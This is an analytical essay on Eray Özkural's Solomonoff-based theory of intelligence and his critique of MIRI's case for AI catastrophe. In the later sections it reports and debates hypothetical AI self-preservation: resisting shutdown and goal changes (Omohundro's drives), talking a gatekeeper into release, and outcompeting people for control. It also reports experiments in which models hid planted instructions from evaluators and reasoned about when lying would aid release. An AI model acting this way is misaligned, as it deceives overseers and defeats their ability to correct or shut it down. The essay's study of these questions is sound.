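# Eray Özkural's critique of the intelligence explosion and of MIRI's case for AI risk

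## Özkural's work and his theory of intelligence

Eray Özkural is a Turkish computer scientist who works on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning machines that can learn to solve problems of any kind. He belongs to a small school that builds on the mathematics of Ray Solomonoff (1926–2009), an American who developed a general theory of prediction in the 1960s. In papers, and online under the name "examachine", Özkural has attacked the argument that a misprogrammed AI may well wipe out humanity, which he regards as a string of improbable assumptions. Much of his attack depends on the technical view that intelligence is the ability to predict, which a machine could have without wanting anything.

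The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is the organisation most closely tied to the argument Özkural attacks. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded it, and it was called the Singularity Institute until 2013. MIRI argues that advanced AI is likely to destroy humanity unless its builders first make its goals safe. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, told the charity evaluator GiveWell (2011) that the institute's most important contribution by far was pointing out this problem. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has made a similar case. Both MIRI and Bostrom rely on the idea of an intelligence explosion, a process in which AI improves AI, so that each gain speeds up the next. The idea goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. In an abstract that Tyler (2011) passed on to a newsgroup in *Learning What to Value*, Daniel Dewey describes it as "repeated self-improvement" by ultraintelligent agents.

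### Bilkent, Solomonoff and the mailing lists

Özkural trained at Bilkent University in Ankara. The computer-science bibliography dblp, on its page *Eray Özkural*, lists his 2013 doctoral thesis on data mining with parallel computers and a series of papers at the annual AGI conference between 2011 and 2018. He was already interested in general AI in July 2004, when he posted *Strong AI research* to the newsgroup comp.ai (Özkural 2004). He asked which laboratories had serious projects, and how much knowledge a machine with general AI would need built in and how much it should learn for itself. The AI researcher Pei Wang pointed him to the AGI mailing list. Much of the early argument about machines smarter than people took place there and on the SL4 list, where Yudkowsky was a regular.

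He met Solomonoff, his main influence, in 2006, when Solomonoff gave seminars at Bilgi University in Istanbul. Özkural (2011) recounts in *Diverse Consequences of Algorithmic Probability* that he told Solomonoff the prediction methods were powerful but made too little use of memory. Solomonoff responded by asking how a machine should learn a better grammar for its programs when it already knows the grammar of its programming language. He also advised Özkural to show learning across a sequence of easy problems before trying a hard one. The two exchanged occasional e-mails until 11 October 2009, and Solomonoff died later that year.

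When Özkural announced new work on the physical limits of intelligence in *Ultimate Intelligence*, he was signing as founder of a research company, Gök Us Sibernetik. In comments on LessWrong, the forum that formed around Yudkowsky's writing, he called the fears about AI "pseudo-scientific", though he also credited Yudkowsky's institute with drawing attention to ethics in AI research. He described his own system as "a tool, not even an agent" and hoped for "trans-sapient performance by 2018", meaning better than human results on a sufficiently wide benchmark, but warned that such estimates should be treated with caution. Neither he nor anyone else had built such a machine by the end of 2018.

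### Solomonoff induction and its price

Solomonoff wanted a general answer to the question of what comes next in a string of data. Take a universal computer M, one that can run any program; this is the reference machine. Now feed it a program made by tossing a fair coin for each bit. Any particular program p, |p| bits long, turns up with probability 2^(−|p|), so a 10-bit program has one chance in 1,024 and a 20-bit program about one in a million. The algorithmic probability of a string x is the chance that a random program prints something beginning with x:

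P(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|), summed over all programs p whose output on M begins with x.

(No valid program may be the opening stretch of a longer one. Without that rule the probabilities could add up to more than 1.)

Suppose x is "01" written a thousand times. One program that prints x contains all 2,000 digits, while another uses a short loop. The loop program is so much shorter that it contributes nearly all of P(x), and it goes on to print another 0. To predict the next digit, one compares P of x followed by 0 with P of x followed by 1. Every program that fits the data contributes to the prediction, but short ones contribute far more. Özkural considers this a complete formal version of Occam's razor, the rule of preferring simpler explanations.

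Solomonoff proved that the method's expected total error is bounded if the data come from a source whose probabilities a program could calculate. The error at each step is the squared difference between the probability that the method gives the next bit and the true one. Over a sequence of any length, the expected sum of these errors is at most −½ ln P(source), where P(source) is the weight that the method gives the true source in advance. This is roughly 0.35k, where k is the length in bits of the shortest program that calculates the source's probabilities. For a 400-bit source, the total stays below about 139 whether the sequence has a thousand bits or a trillion, so the errors must approach zero.

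Nobody can run this predictor exactly, because calculating P(x) requires knowing whether each program's output will ever begin with x. Some programs run forever without printing anything, and Alan Turing proved that no general procedure can identify them all. Running more programs for longer and adding up the weights of those that produce x gives estimates that approach P(x) from below, but there is no way to know how much is still missing. Solomonoff did not consider this a serious practical obstacle, and neither does Özkural, but the time needed to run the programs is one.

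The standard way to look for good programs is Levin search, named after the mathematician Leonid Levin. It sets a time limit t, runs each candidate program c for a time t·P(c), and if nothing works, doubles t and starts again. More probable programs get more time, and a program stuck in a loop is stopped when its time runs out. A solution s that needs running time t(s) gets enough once t reaches t(s)/P(s), a quantity Solomonoff called the conceptual jump size. Since doubling the limit can overshoot this by a factor of two, Özkural puts the maximum search time at 2·t(s)/P(s). The failed earlier rounds can double that again, but a factor of two is negligible compared with 1/P(s).

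A 400-bit solution is only as long as fifty characters of ordinary text, but its P(s) is 2^(−400), so the search takes on the order of 10^120 times as long as running the solution. A machine that had tested a billion billion programs every second since the Big Bang would have tested fewer than 10^36.

Solomonoff's remedy was incremental learning, in which the machine keeps what it found in earlier problems so that useful pieces become easier to reuse. Özkural calculates how much search this can save. The information in a solution s, in bits, is H(s) = −log₂ P(s). If the machine has already solved a problem with solution s₁, the information it still has to find for s₂ drops from H(s₂) to H(s₂ | s₁), and the search becomes shorter by a factor of up to 2^(H(s₂) − H(s₂ | s₁)). If the two solutions share ten bits, the search can be up to 1,024 times shorter. The time the machine spends updating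 its memory and looking things up reduces the saving.

This saving is large, but it doesn't make the 400-bit problem solvable, because 2^390 trials are as infeasible as 2^400. To reduce the search to 40 bits, about a trillion trials, the machine must already have 360 of the 400 bits from earlier work, acquired in steps that were each small enough to search. Success therefore depends almost entirely on the order in which someone presents the problems. Solomonoff listed the design of such training sequences among the open questions of his programme, and Özkural's own system does not resolve it.

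### The axioms

Özkural thinks that Solomonoff in effect turned AI into a science with axioms. He states them informally:

- **AI0:** the machine must possess a universal computer.
- **AI1:** it must be able to learn any solution that this computer's code can express.
- **AI2:** it must predict with probabilities.
- **AI3:** it must have a principle of induction, such as Occam's razor.
- **AI4:** it must use earlier experience to speed up later prediction.
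- **AI5:** its design must make self-improvement feasible in realistic operation.

AI1 already implies AI0, which Özkural keeps for historical reasons. He reads AI0 to AI3 out of Solomonoff's work, adds AI4 based on his own experiments, and calls AI5 "entirely optional", since a fairly compact system might reach human-level intelligence without a special architecture. He derives no theorems from these axioms, and they work more as a checklist for judging whether a design could ever be general. The checklist is also open to dispute. The statisticians Chris Wallace and David Dowe recommended non-universal models for practical work, which conflicts with AI0 and AI1, and Özkural grants that the question will have to be settled by experiment.

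Özkural's axioms require neither autonomy nor a body, and these omissions matter more to his dispute with MIRI than what the axioms include. Solomonoff wanted a machine that would find cures for cancer and better superconductors, and did not mind if it could never pass for a human. A system could satisfy every axiom while only answering the questions put to it, and Özkural later built on this to claim that such a machine is harmless.

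### Six small problems

Özkural tested AI4 with a program called Teramachine, which he ran on 144 processor cores at a Turkish supercomputing centre (*Teraflop-scale Incremental Machine Learning*, 2011). Teramachine searches for programs written in Scheme, a compact general-purpose language. A grammar with a probability for each rule determines which programs it tries first and also serves as its long-term memory. After solving a problem, Teramachine raises the probability of the rules that the solution used and adds three things to the grammar: the solution itself as a ready-made part, outlines of the solution with the details left blank, and fragments that recur across several solutions.

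Özkural gave the machine six functions to discover from two to four examples each: squaring, addition, a test for zero, the fourth power, and the logical operations NAND and XOR. The sequence took 7,150 seconds with the memory updates switched off and 245.1 seconds with them on, a 29-fold difference. On the fourth power, the machine applied its earlier program for squaring twice and finished 272 times faster. The speedup was even greater for XOR, where the time fell from 1,849 seconds to about 4. The updates used 1,293 extra bytes of memory.

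The experiment is a sound controlled comparison and shows knowledge passing from one problem to the next, but it shows very little else. The hardest solutions carried only about 32 bits of information under the original grammar, yet without memory each took most of an hour to find on a supercomputer. NAND and XOR each have four possible inputs, so four examples specify the whole function and leave nothing to predict. The order of the problems also helps the system, since squaring comes before the fourth power. Özkural calculated that at human processing speed, which he put at 100 teraflops, his system would solve all the problems in 1.25 seconds, "(arguably) better than most human students", but the students would not need the problems in such a helpful order.

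*Gigamachine* (Özkural, 2017) describes a simpler version for desktop computers, which shows more clearly where the difficulty starts. The last of what Özkural calls its "toy problems" was the factorial function (4! = 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24), a beginner's programming exercise. The machine had a program that covered the first four examples, but Özkural stopped it after it had spent more than a day on the fifth.

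The leading AI systems today are neural networks, very large collections of numbers that training adjusts little by little in whichever direction reduces the error. Levin search has no such guidance, because it rejects a program that almost works just as it rejects one that crashes, and then tries the next. This is probably the main reason networks could grow to their present size while program search remained limited to problems like computing squares and fourth powers.

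Still, neural networks give his theory some support, and his emphasis on prediction and transfer has held up much better than his search method. Large language models get most of their knowledge from predicting the next piece of text, and what they learn carries over to problems that nobody trained them on separately, which is something like what a follower of Solomonoff would have hoped for. A language model that writes code also does the job of Özkural's grammar, because it concentrates the search on programs that might work, though it has vastly more in its memory than Teramachine's 18 kilobytes. Özkural evidently took an interest in deep learning, since dblp lists a 2018 conference paper of his on its foundations.

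### Can physics choose the reference machine?

Solomonoff's theory has a long-standing weakness because program lengths depend on the reference machine, and one can always build a universal computer on which a chosen string has a one-bit program. The usual defence is that any two universal computers can imitate each other, so their program lengths differ by no more than the length of a translator. This fixed difference stops mattering with endless data, but it can decide the prediction when there is little. The problem also affects work built on the theory. Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, showed that a well-known measure of intelligence by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter is biased unless one restricts the choice of universal machine.

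Özkural (2015), in *Ultimate Intelligence Part I*, proposes using the universe as the reference machine. Because every bit takes up space, he replaces the length of the shortest program with the volume of the smallest physical device that can emit the message. A device M of volume V(M) gets a weight proportional to e^(−λV(M)), where λ is a constant, instead of the 2^(−|p|) given to a program p. The philosopher Panu Raatikainen had built perverse reference machines by reshuffling the numbering of programs. Özkural replies that a device storing such a reshuffling would need extra space and would therefore get less weight than a smaller device.

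That is a good answer to Raatikainen, but it may not remove the charge of arbitrariness, because it replaces the choice of a programming language with the choice of a physical quantity and a constant. Özkural offers six alternatives to volume, based on the energy or the action (energy multiplied by time) that a device needs to run, to be built, or both, and he gives no argument that settles which to use. He calls 1 the unbiased value of the constant λ but thinks that a smaller one may be preferable "for physical reasons". He also favours measuring volume in Planck units, the tiny natural units of physics. A cubic micrometre contains more than 10^86 of these, so with λ at 1, a device larger by that amount would have its weight cut by a factor of more than e^(10^86). The smallest device would then leave all the others with almost no influence, whereas Solomonoff wanted many explanations to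 count.

Özkural acknowledges that the proposal is also hard to use. Nobody has a full account of computation at the lowest level of physics, and a machine that starts from there would be hopeless at human-scale problems without a large store of prior knowledge. He therefore adds a memory bank and measures complexity relative to its contents, which makes the measure depend on the observer again. Solomonoff had also considered an objective machine, but dropped it because it contained no prior knowledge.

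Part I also argues that Solomonoff's guarantee covers every physical process. The guarantee requires a source with computable probabilities. Özkural points out that a finite region with finite energy can hold only a finite amount of information, and that a quantum computer could simulate any local quantum system. He concludes that physics has "proven" that the method applies this widely. This goes too far, because finitely many states can still have probabilities that no program could calculate exactly. His conclusion also needs the assumption that the laws of nature are computable, which most physicists would probably grant.

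### Agents as predictors

Legg and Hutter measure an agent's intelligence by the reward it would collect across all computable environments, giving simpler environments more weight. An agent is a system that chooses actions to reach a goal, so a system without goals has no intelligence to measure. In *Ultimate Intelligence Part III*, Özkural (2017) objects that this definition seems to exclude expert systems, search programs and most machine-learning tools, and that reward is not a physical quantity. He proposes instead: "Intelligence measures the capability of a mechanism to solve prediction problems."

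The rival view's ideal machine is Hutter's AIXI, a theoretical agent that combines Solomonoff induction with the pursuit of reward. In March 2016, in *Proof that AIXI is more intelligent than plain induction*, Özkural (2016) asked the MAGIC mailing list, a forum for the mathematics of general AI, where he could find such a proof. Vaibhav Gavane, who had published on AIXI, told him that he was "flogging a dead horse" but did not provide one. Gavane cited Hutter's result that AIXI can also predict sequences, though with a looser bound on its errors. This result gives little support to either side, because a pure prediction task does not use an agent's ability to act.

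Özkural then tries to show that agents are fundamentally predictors. He uses operator induction, a version of Solomonoff's method that learns from pairs of questions and answers. It scores each candidate rule by multiplying 2^(−length of the rule) by the probability that the rule gives to the observed answers, and it predicts from a mixture of rules weighted by score. Suppose an agent has a record of what it sensed, did and received as reward at each of n steps. Each stretch of that record, from step i to step j, provides one pair. The question contains the history before i, the action taken at i, and the two step numbers, and the answer is the total reward over the stretch. A thousand steps yield about half a million such pairs. Once the agent has learned to answer these questions, it can predict the total reward that would follow each available action and take the action with the highest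 prediction. Özkural argues that picking the largest number from a list takes no intelligence, so all the intelligence must lie in the prediction.

This argument has a gap, because the recorded rewards depended on what the agent went on to do at the time, good or bad. A machine that learns from them predicts what an action leads to if its later behaviour stays much the same, but the best plan may be unlike anything it has tried. Finding that plan takes either deliberate experiment or a search through possible futures. Özkural himself cites a design by Jürgen Schmidhuber in which one module learns a model of the world and a separate one searches for the best plan. He would say that the planner is only another use of Levin search. He may be right, but then deciding what to do is still a hard problem in its own right, and he has not reduced it to prediction.

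Özkural prefers his second agent because it needs no reward. It is based on the neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle, according to which a living thing persists by keeping its surprise at what it senses low. It can do so by improving its internal model or by acting so that its sensations match its expectations. Özkural shows that the quantity to be minimised, the complexity of the model plus the information needed to encode the sensations given the model, has the same form as the negative logarithm of the score in operator induction. He adds that this establishes an equivalence between models but does not explain how to compute anything. He expects such an agent to be curious, since exploring reduces its errors, although it could also avoid surprise by staying where nothing happens. The agent fits poorly with the rest of his theory because its sole aim is self-preservation,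 one of the traits that MIRI expects to make an autonomous AI dangerous.

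## Why Özkural rejects the argument for AI catastrophe

### The argument he attacks

The idea that an AI would try to preserve itself comes mainly from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), he considered a very capable robot whose only goal is to win at chess. The robot can't win games if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to resist. It also has reasons to stop people from changing its goal and to acquire more computing power. Omohundro called such tendencies drives. They require no emotions or survival instinct, and he expected them in any sufficiently advanced AI whose designers had not deliberately counteracted them.

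Yudkowsky argued in *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (2011) that it is very hard to give such a machine a goal whose results people would welcome, because human values have many parts and a future that lacks even one could be worthless to us. An AI with the sole goal of making people happy, for example, might repeat one pleasant moment in every brain forever. Bostrom added that greater intelligence would not correct a badly chosen goal, because almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. In his best-known example, a machine destroys the world to make paperclips.

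MIRI's 2025 essay *The Problem* applies these ideas to present-day AI. It argues that an AI able to complete long projects in an unpredictable world must keep pursuing its goal despite obstacles. If the goal is to move a ball up a hill, a person in the way is an obstacle just as a wall is, and so is any attempt to switch the AI off. MIRI expects developers to fail to give a superintelligent AI the goals they intend, because they train such systems without understanding what the training produces. The AI would then outcompete people for control and resources. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% if governments do not step in.

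In *Godseed*, Özkural (2014) denies that misprogrammed AI poses an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. He calls people who believe in this risk "AI eschatologists" and lists the assumptions he thinks they leave unstated. The direct replies to him came from commenters on LessWrong. Yudkowsky wrote his fuller replies to better-known critics, and MIRI's essay does not mention Özkural.

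### Tools and agents

Özkural first rejects the assumption that an AI must be an agent. Speech and face recognition programs are not agents, and neither was the general system he was building. He suspects that people make this assumption because they think AIXI, the ideal reward-seeking agent, is the only way to formulate general intelligence. A question-answering machine learns, solves the problems put to it and has no will of its own. His example is a program that tells edible mushrooms from poisonous ones. He mentions a scenario in which a politician asks such a machine how to win an election and gets a plan that ends humanity, but he considers the scenario too ridiculous to discuss.

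He had already made a more practical version of this case on LessWrong. Alexander Kruel published interviews about AI risk there between 2011 and 2013 (Gyrodiot 2020, *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series*), and Özkural was one of the people he questioned (LessWrong, *Interview series on risks from AI*). In a comment under his own interview, Özkural asked who would want a bartender that could solve problems in general relativity while cleaning glasses. He also argued that a fire-rescue robot does not need to be able to wonder whether to exterminate humanity after the fire is out. He thought specialised tools would do these jobs and that "artificial persons simply aren't needed". One reply was that the institute had never proposed building artificial persons. Another was that people are too slow to stay involved in every decision a machine makes.

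Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, put a similar objection to the institute in 2012, in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute*. He distinguished a tool, which works out the best action for achieving some aim and displays it, as a route planner does, from an agent, which also carries it out. Yudkowsky replied that year that route planners are a misleading model because their users understand both the aim, a short journey, and the proposed route. He argued that a tool for finding a cure for cancer would search a vast space of plans, and that nobody could fully check the plan it selected. The tool would also have to select which of the plan's countless side effects to mention, which would require knowledge of what people care about.

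This makes the politician's question less absurd than Özkural thinks. The mushroom program gives one of two answers, but a plan to win an election might have hundreds of steps, and the machine would have selected it only because it predicted that the plan would succeed. The plan could do great harm without the machine wanting anything. Still, people would have to carry it out and could stop halfway, so a question-answering machine seems safer than an agent with the same abilities.

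However, a predictor can easily be turned into an agent. Özkural himself did this in his later work by having a predictor pick the action with the highest predicted reward. Developers now build agents in much the same way. A short program prompts a language model for the next action, carries it out, feeds the result back to the model and repeats. Özkural planned something similar for his own harmless tool. Once the next version of its core was ready, he meant to write agent code to show that the tool could run robots.

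In *Musk on AGI Timeframes*, a LessWrong discussion of Elon Musk's warnings about AI, the commenter gjm agreed with Özkural that AI need not be autonomous. But gjm argued that many people would surely work towards autonomous agents, and that one team could be enough to expose everyone to the risk. The first prediction has come true, so there is little reason left to hope that nobody will need agents. MIRI observes that goal-directed behaviour is economically useful and that the leading AI companies are deliberately pursuing it. It cites OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model that planned further ahead and pursued its tasks more tenaciously than earlier language models.

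### Can engineers simply program good goals?

Özkural also denies that an AI will "necessarily" have harmful drives. He accepts that an open-ended, selfish goal could be harmful in a fully autonomous agent, and *Godseed* describes several goals that would end in disaster. He thinks designers can avoid such harm by limiting the machine's autonomy, adding constraints such as a rule against interfering with others, or choosing unselfish goals that have an end point. He considers maximising paperclips a ridiculous goal from which we can learn nothing about competent design.

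Omohundro would have agreed with most of this, since he expected the drives only where designers failed to counteract them. The dispute is about how difficult it is to counteract them. On LessWrong, a commenter asked Özkural about Yudkowsky's "AI box" experiment, in which Yudkowsky played an AI and tried to talk a human gatekeeper into letting it out. Özkural answered, with many insults, that he could program an agent never to want to leave its box, so nobody would need to imprison it. The user gjm asked how sure he would be after twenty rounds in which the AI had modified itself or designed its own successor. One could refuse to build AIs that do this, gjm added, but people would be strongly tempted to use a very clever machine to make a cleverer one.

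Özkural's own machine searched for short programs in Scheme, so "program" was a natural word for him, but it fits current AI badly. Developers train a language model until its behaviour scores well and then test the result; they don't write its goals into its code. MIRI therefore separates the problem of choosing the right goal from the problem of getting any chosen goal into the machine, and considers the second more fundamental. MIRI compares this second problem to evolution, which in effect selected humans for having descendants but produced creatures that love sweet and fatty food even when it harms them. On this view the paperclip story is almost optimistic, since its engineers at least get the goal they asked for. Özkural's complaint about silly goals is a fair criticism of that older example, but it does not address this argument.

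Özkural has a better case on constraints. MIRI says that a dangerous AI buried without a network connection would be harmless but useless. But less extreme limits are possible. An employer can restrict what an agent can spend, how long it runs and which systems it can reach, and still get useful work from it. MIRI worries that a system much cleverer than its supervisors would find ways around such limits, and neither side has a test that would settle the question.

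### Multiplying the steps

Özkural thinks the argument for catastrophe makes an improbable event seem probable by breaking it into steps that each look only slightly fantastic. He compares the result with Bertrand Russell's orbiting teapot, which nobody can disprove and nobody has any reason to believe in. For the steps themselves he uses a summary by Ben Goertzel, another AGI researcher, which runs roughly as follows:

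1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would be very unlikely to be friendly to humans.
2. Human values are complex and fragile, so an AI with roughly human values may soon drift into having little respect for them.
3. Once AI reaches a certain level, a hard takeoff (self-improvement too fast for people to respond to) is fairly likely.
4. Unless it starts from a provably friendly AI, a hard takeoff will very probably produce an AI that does not respect humans' right to exist.

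A critic wrote this list, and MIRI might well word it differently. Critics have had trouble finding an official version. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu complained in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025) that there was "no standard argument to respond to".

Özkural gives no probabilities for the four steps, though he says a hard takeoff is less likely than extraterrestrials governing the world. If each step has a 50% chance, the chance of all four is about 6%. At 90% each it is 66%, and at 10% each it is one in 10,000. He says that a figure like 20% for extinction would require quite high probabilities, but 67% for each step is enough. MIRI's 90% would require about 97% for each. Splitting an argument into steps is a good way to expose overconfidence, but the result here depends almost entirely on the probabilities assigned to the steps, and Özkural mostly asserts that they are low.

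The multiplication is also valid only if each number is conditional, meaning that it gives the chance of a step assuming the earlier steps are true. Suppose four steps all depend on whether an AI's goals are hard to control, and that this is a coin toss. If the goals are hard to control, each step has a 90% chance of being true, and if they are easy to control, each has a 10% chance. Each step then has a 50% chance overall, and multiplying those overall chances gives 6%. The correct figure is about 33%, because the goals are hard to control half the time, and in those cases all four steps are true 66% of the time.

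Goertzel's steps don't form a simple chain, either. The first two mainly support the fourth, so someone with other reasons to believe the fourth doesn't need them. This matters because the first step is weak. Özkural calls it the doctrine that "Intelligence is the original sin" and points out that we know only human and animal minds and have never surveyed the space of possible ones. Developers also don't pick minds at random; they train them on enormous amounts of human writing. With its newer argument about training, MIRI tries to support the fourth step without relying on the first two. If it succeeds, only the probabilities of the last two steps need to be multiplied, and at 50% each they give 25%.

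There may also be several routes to disaster. MIRI compares the future to a lottery in which most tickets lose. If there are five independent routes, each with a 6% chance, the chance of at least one happening is 1 − 0.94⁵, or 27%. Some routes may not need a hard takeoff. Bengio argues in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* that an AI could be catastrophically dangerous without surpassing people at everything, as long as it could manipulate or pay them to act for it. But routes are rarely independent, and nearly all of those in MIRI's essay require a superintelligent AI with unintended goals. If the chance of such an AI is 10%, the combined chance of disaster by those routes cannot exceed 10%, however many things the AI might do.

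Even the figures that favor Özkural don't support his teapot comparison. Most people would not board a plane with a 6% chance of crashing, and Bengio argues that the scale of the possible harm makes even a small probability worth taking seriously. In *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*, the researcher Ben Garfinkel explains that he no longer finds the central argument of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* very compelling but still regards AI safety as a high priority.

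### Does more intelligence bring better ethics?

Özkural expects intelligence to make machines safer. Heavy industrial robots have killed people in accidents, and a more intelligent robot might have reacted in time. He believes intelligence also improves morals, because intelligent agents understand the world better, "including ethics", and so form better goals. He also questions whether we can depend on human values at all if they are as fragile as Yudkowsky thinks.

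That question rests on a misreading of Yudkowsky, who meant that an incomplete description of human values could lead to terrible results. People may hold their values firmly and still be unable to write them all down, though it is less clear now that anybody has to. Hear This Idea's *Katja Grace on Slowing Down AI*, an interview with the founder of the research project AI Impacts, discusses how fragile value is, given that deep learning systems seem fairly good at understanding what people want.

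But an agent can understand human values without sharing them. A good con artist knows exactly what his victims care about and uses it against them. MIRI makes the same distinction when it says that an AI can pass an ethics test without having human values. Özkural ought to agree, since his own theory treats intelligence as prediction and separates it from goals. Under that theory, an intelligent machine should become very good at predicting which acts people will call wrong, but it has no reason to avoid them. He can correctly say that intelligence helps an agent that already wants to behave well, but this doesn't explain how the agent comes to want that.

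Özkural thought researchers should settle such matters by experimenting on AGI agents to find out how they fail and how to correct them. A commenter objected that the worst failures would appear only after someone had built AGI, when nobody could undo them. Researchers have since run such experiments on weaker systems.

MIRI cites *Sleeper Agents*, a January 2024 experiment in which a team at the AI company Anthropic gave a model secret instructions during training. The model hid them from evaluators and tried, not very competently, to work out when a lie would improve its chances of release. Later that year Apollo Research, which tests AI models, reported similar behaviour in a preview version of o1. MIRI expects models to get better at such deception as they become more capable. The experiment counts somewhat against Özkural, because the model used what intelligence it had to protect its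 instructions rather than question them. But the team had planted those instructions, so the experiment is evidence that a model can hide a bad aim, not that it would acquire one unprompted.

MIRI also does not think that present training methods can supply the missing motive. It compares a trained model to a tiger that has learned not to eat its keeper because it knows the consequences, but still does not care whether the keeper lives. The comparison does little to support this view, because a language model, unlike a tiger, learns from an enormous amount of human writing about right and wrong.

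### Whose values, and who enforces a ban?

Yudkowsky's early answer to the problem of values was coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), under which an AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more and thought more clearly. Özkural replies that human preferences "contradict wildly and manifestly", that most people hold superstitious views, and that nobody is obviously fit to train such a machine. In his comment under Kruel's interview, he called CEV "totalitarian sounding" and wrote that he wanted humans to remain in charge. Contradictions among people's present wishes do not refute CEV, which was meant to rely on their improved wishes. But his doubt is reasonable, because the improved wishes might not agree either. The same doubt counts against his own proposal that engineers program "intelligent goals", since the engineers may also disagree with one another.

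Özkural's most serious political charge is that Bostrom and Yudkowsky often propose a UN-controlled friendly AI that would stop everyone else from building dangerous ones. He calls this a dictatorship that no free society would accept. He seems to have combined several ideas, including CEV, which did involve a single AI with enormous influence, and Bostrom's "singleton", a world order with one decision-maker at the top. Neither requires the UN to run an AI. MIRI's immediate plans were much more modest. According to Open Philanthropy's *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Yudkowsky would next describe open problems in friendly AI, perhaps posting the first draft on Facebook, while colleagues organised workshops.

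Özkural argued that banning AI would mean banning computer science, and that this would be even less plausible than regulating cryptographic software. His argument has become more relevant now that MIRI is asking for a worldwide ban on developing superintelligence. As a first step, MIRI wants an "off switch", the means for governments to shut down the most advanced AI projects. Governments would track the necessary hardware and confine advanced work to a limited number of monitored sites. Özkural's argument is too sweeping as an answer to this plan, since the largest AI models need huge data centres full of specialised chips, which a government can restrict while leaving most computing alone. His comparison with cryptography would be stronger if better methods let small groups build dangerous systems on ordinary hardware.

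Özkural worries more about the people who use the machines than about the machines themselves. He points out that drone strikes already kill with very little machine intelligence, and he urged AGI researchers to have nothing to do with the military. He also thought Bostrom was wrong to picture a few powerful owners of AI, because the technology would become as widespread as the internet. An engineer able to build something smarter than himself, he added, "probably isn't that stupid or reckless". These two reassurances conflict, because the more widespread the technology is, the more teams have to be careful. MIRI argues for a worldwide ban on the grounds that cautious projects cannot stop careless ones.

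Özkural's concern about power applies to the ban itself, because someone would have to inspect data centres in every country and decide when to shut them down. In its essay, MIRI calls its proposal "a large ask" and mentions the need for a chain of command, but does not say who should lead it or how anyone could remove them.

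## Whether an intelligence explosion is possible

Özkural later ranked a hard takeoff as less plausible than secret rule by extraterrestrials, but in 2011 he thought the conditions for runaway technological progress could exist by 2023. He took the idea of runaway progress from Solomonoff, who called the moment it happens the "infinity point".

### Solomonoff's equations

Solomonoff (1985) laid out seven milestones in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*. Milestone A was the 1956 Dartmouth meeting, where modern AI research began. B is a general theory of problem solving, C is a machine that can usefully work on improving itself, and D is one that can read almost any English text and use what it has read. E is a machine that solves problems about as well as a human in fields such as mathematics and science. At F, machines match the whole community of computer scientists, and at G they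 exceed it many times over. Özkural judged in 2011 that B had arrived with Solomonoff's theory and C with Alpha, Solomonoff's 2002 design for a self-improving system. Counting Alpha was generous, since it was only a plan. He thought D was still to come. Language models have since reached D, and in mathematics they have reached E.

The infinity comes from two assumptions. Let c be the size of the computer science community, counting machines as well as people, with c = 1 at the start. Let x be the computing power that a dollar buys. Spending money at a rate R adds machine researchers, and a larger community makes computing cheaper faster:

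dc/dt = R·x

d(ln x)/dt = A·c

In 1985, computing power per dollar was doubling about every four years, so Solomonoff set A to (ln 2)/4, or 0.173. Combining the equations gives dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R. Because of the c², a community twice as large eventually grows about four times as fast, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If one doubling took four years, the next would take two, then one, then six months, and infinitely many would fit into eight years. R = 1 means spending enough each year to buy, at the starting price, machines equal to the whole human community. Solomonoff calculates that growth would then reach infinity in 4.62 years, or in 21.5 years with a hundredth of the money.

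He did not take the infinity literally. He wrote that such results usually mean the equations have stopped being valid, and that his depended on computing costs continuing to fall through technologies nobody had discovered yet. His only basis for expecting this was "a faith based on performance of the past". He instead predicted growth of at least a hundredfold. He used guesses about hardware prices to estimate that the process would start in about 2025 and reach the infinity point some 11 years later.

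### Matching the brain's efficiency

Özkural wanted a date that would hold even if nobody worked out how to build general AI. He argued that people could simulate human brains instead, and that cheap intellectual work would spread through the economy once a simulation ran faster than a brain and used less energy. So he calculated when chips would match the brain's energy efficiency.

Özkural estimated that the brain performs about 5 teraflops per watt, a teraflop being a trillion arithmetic operations per second. This corresponds to the robotics researcher Hans Moravec's estimate of 100 teraflops, divided by the brain's 20 watts. Fermi, a graphics chip that Nvidia announced in 2009, performed about 6 gigaflops per watt, making it about 830 times less efficient. If efficiency improved by 85% a year, as Nvidia projected, the gap would close in about 11 years. Özkural allowed 12, which gave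 2023. The engineer Jonathan Koomey had found a slower trend, with efficiency doubling every 18 months. At that rate, closing the gap would take 9.7 doublings, or 14.5 years, which gave 2026.

Whether the forecast came true depends on how precisely the chip calculates. The 2009 figure fits 32-bit arithmetic. Nvidia's B200, an AI chip from 2024, draws about 1,000 watts, and its peak speeds work out roughly as follows:

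| Length of each number | Teraflops per watt | Compared with a brain at 5 teraflops per watt |
|---|---|---|
| 32 bits | 0.08 | 1/60 |
| 16 bits | 2.2 | a little under half |
| 8 bits | 4.5 | 90% |
| 4 bits | 9 | almost double |

The 2026 date is about right for 8-bit arithmetic but badly wrong for 32-bit arithmetic, where efficiency rose only about 13-fold in 15 years, a doubling every four years. Chip designers got most of the remaining gain by using shorter numbers, which are good enough for neural networks.

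The figure for the brain is even less certain. In *Artificial Intelligence and Brain Simulation Probes for Interstellar Expeditions*, an extended version of a 2013 conference report, Özkural (2018) made a new worst-case estimate by multiplying the 164 trillion synapses of the neocortex by a maximum of 1,500 bits per second each. He converted the result to 3,800 teraflops, in effect counting 64 bits as one operation. That comes to 192 teraflops per watt, 38 times his earlier figure. Starting from a more efficient chip and applying Koomey's trend, he got 2030 for human-level efficiency and 2035 for the infinity point. By this standard the B200 is still 21 times less efficient than a brain, even when it uses 4-bit numbers.

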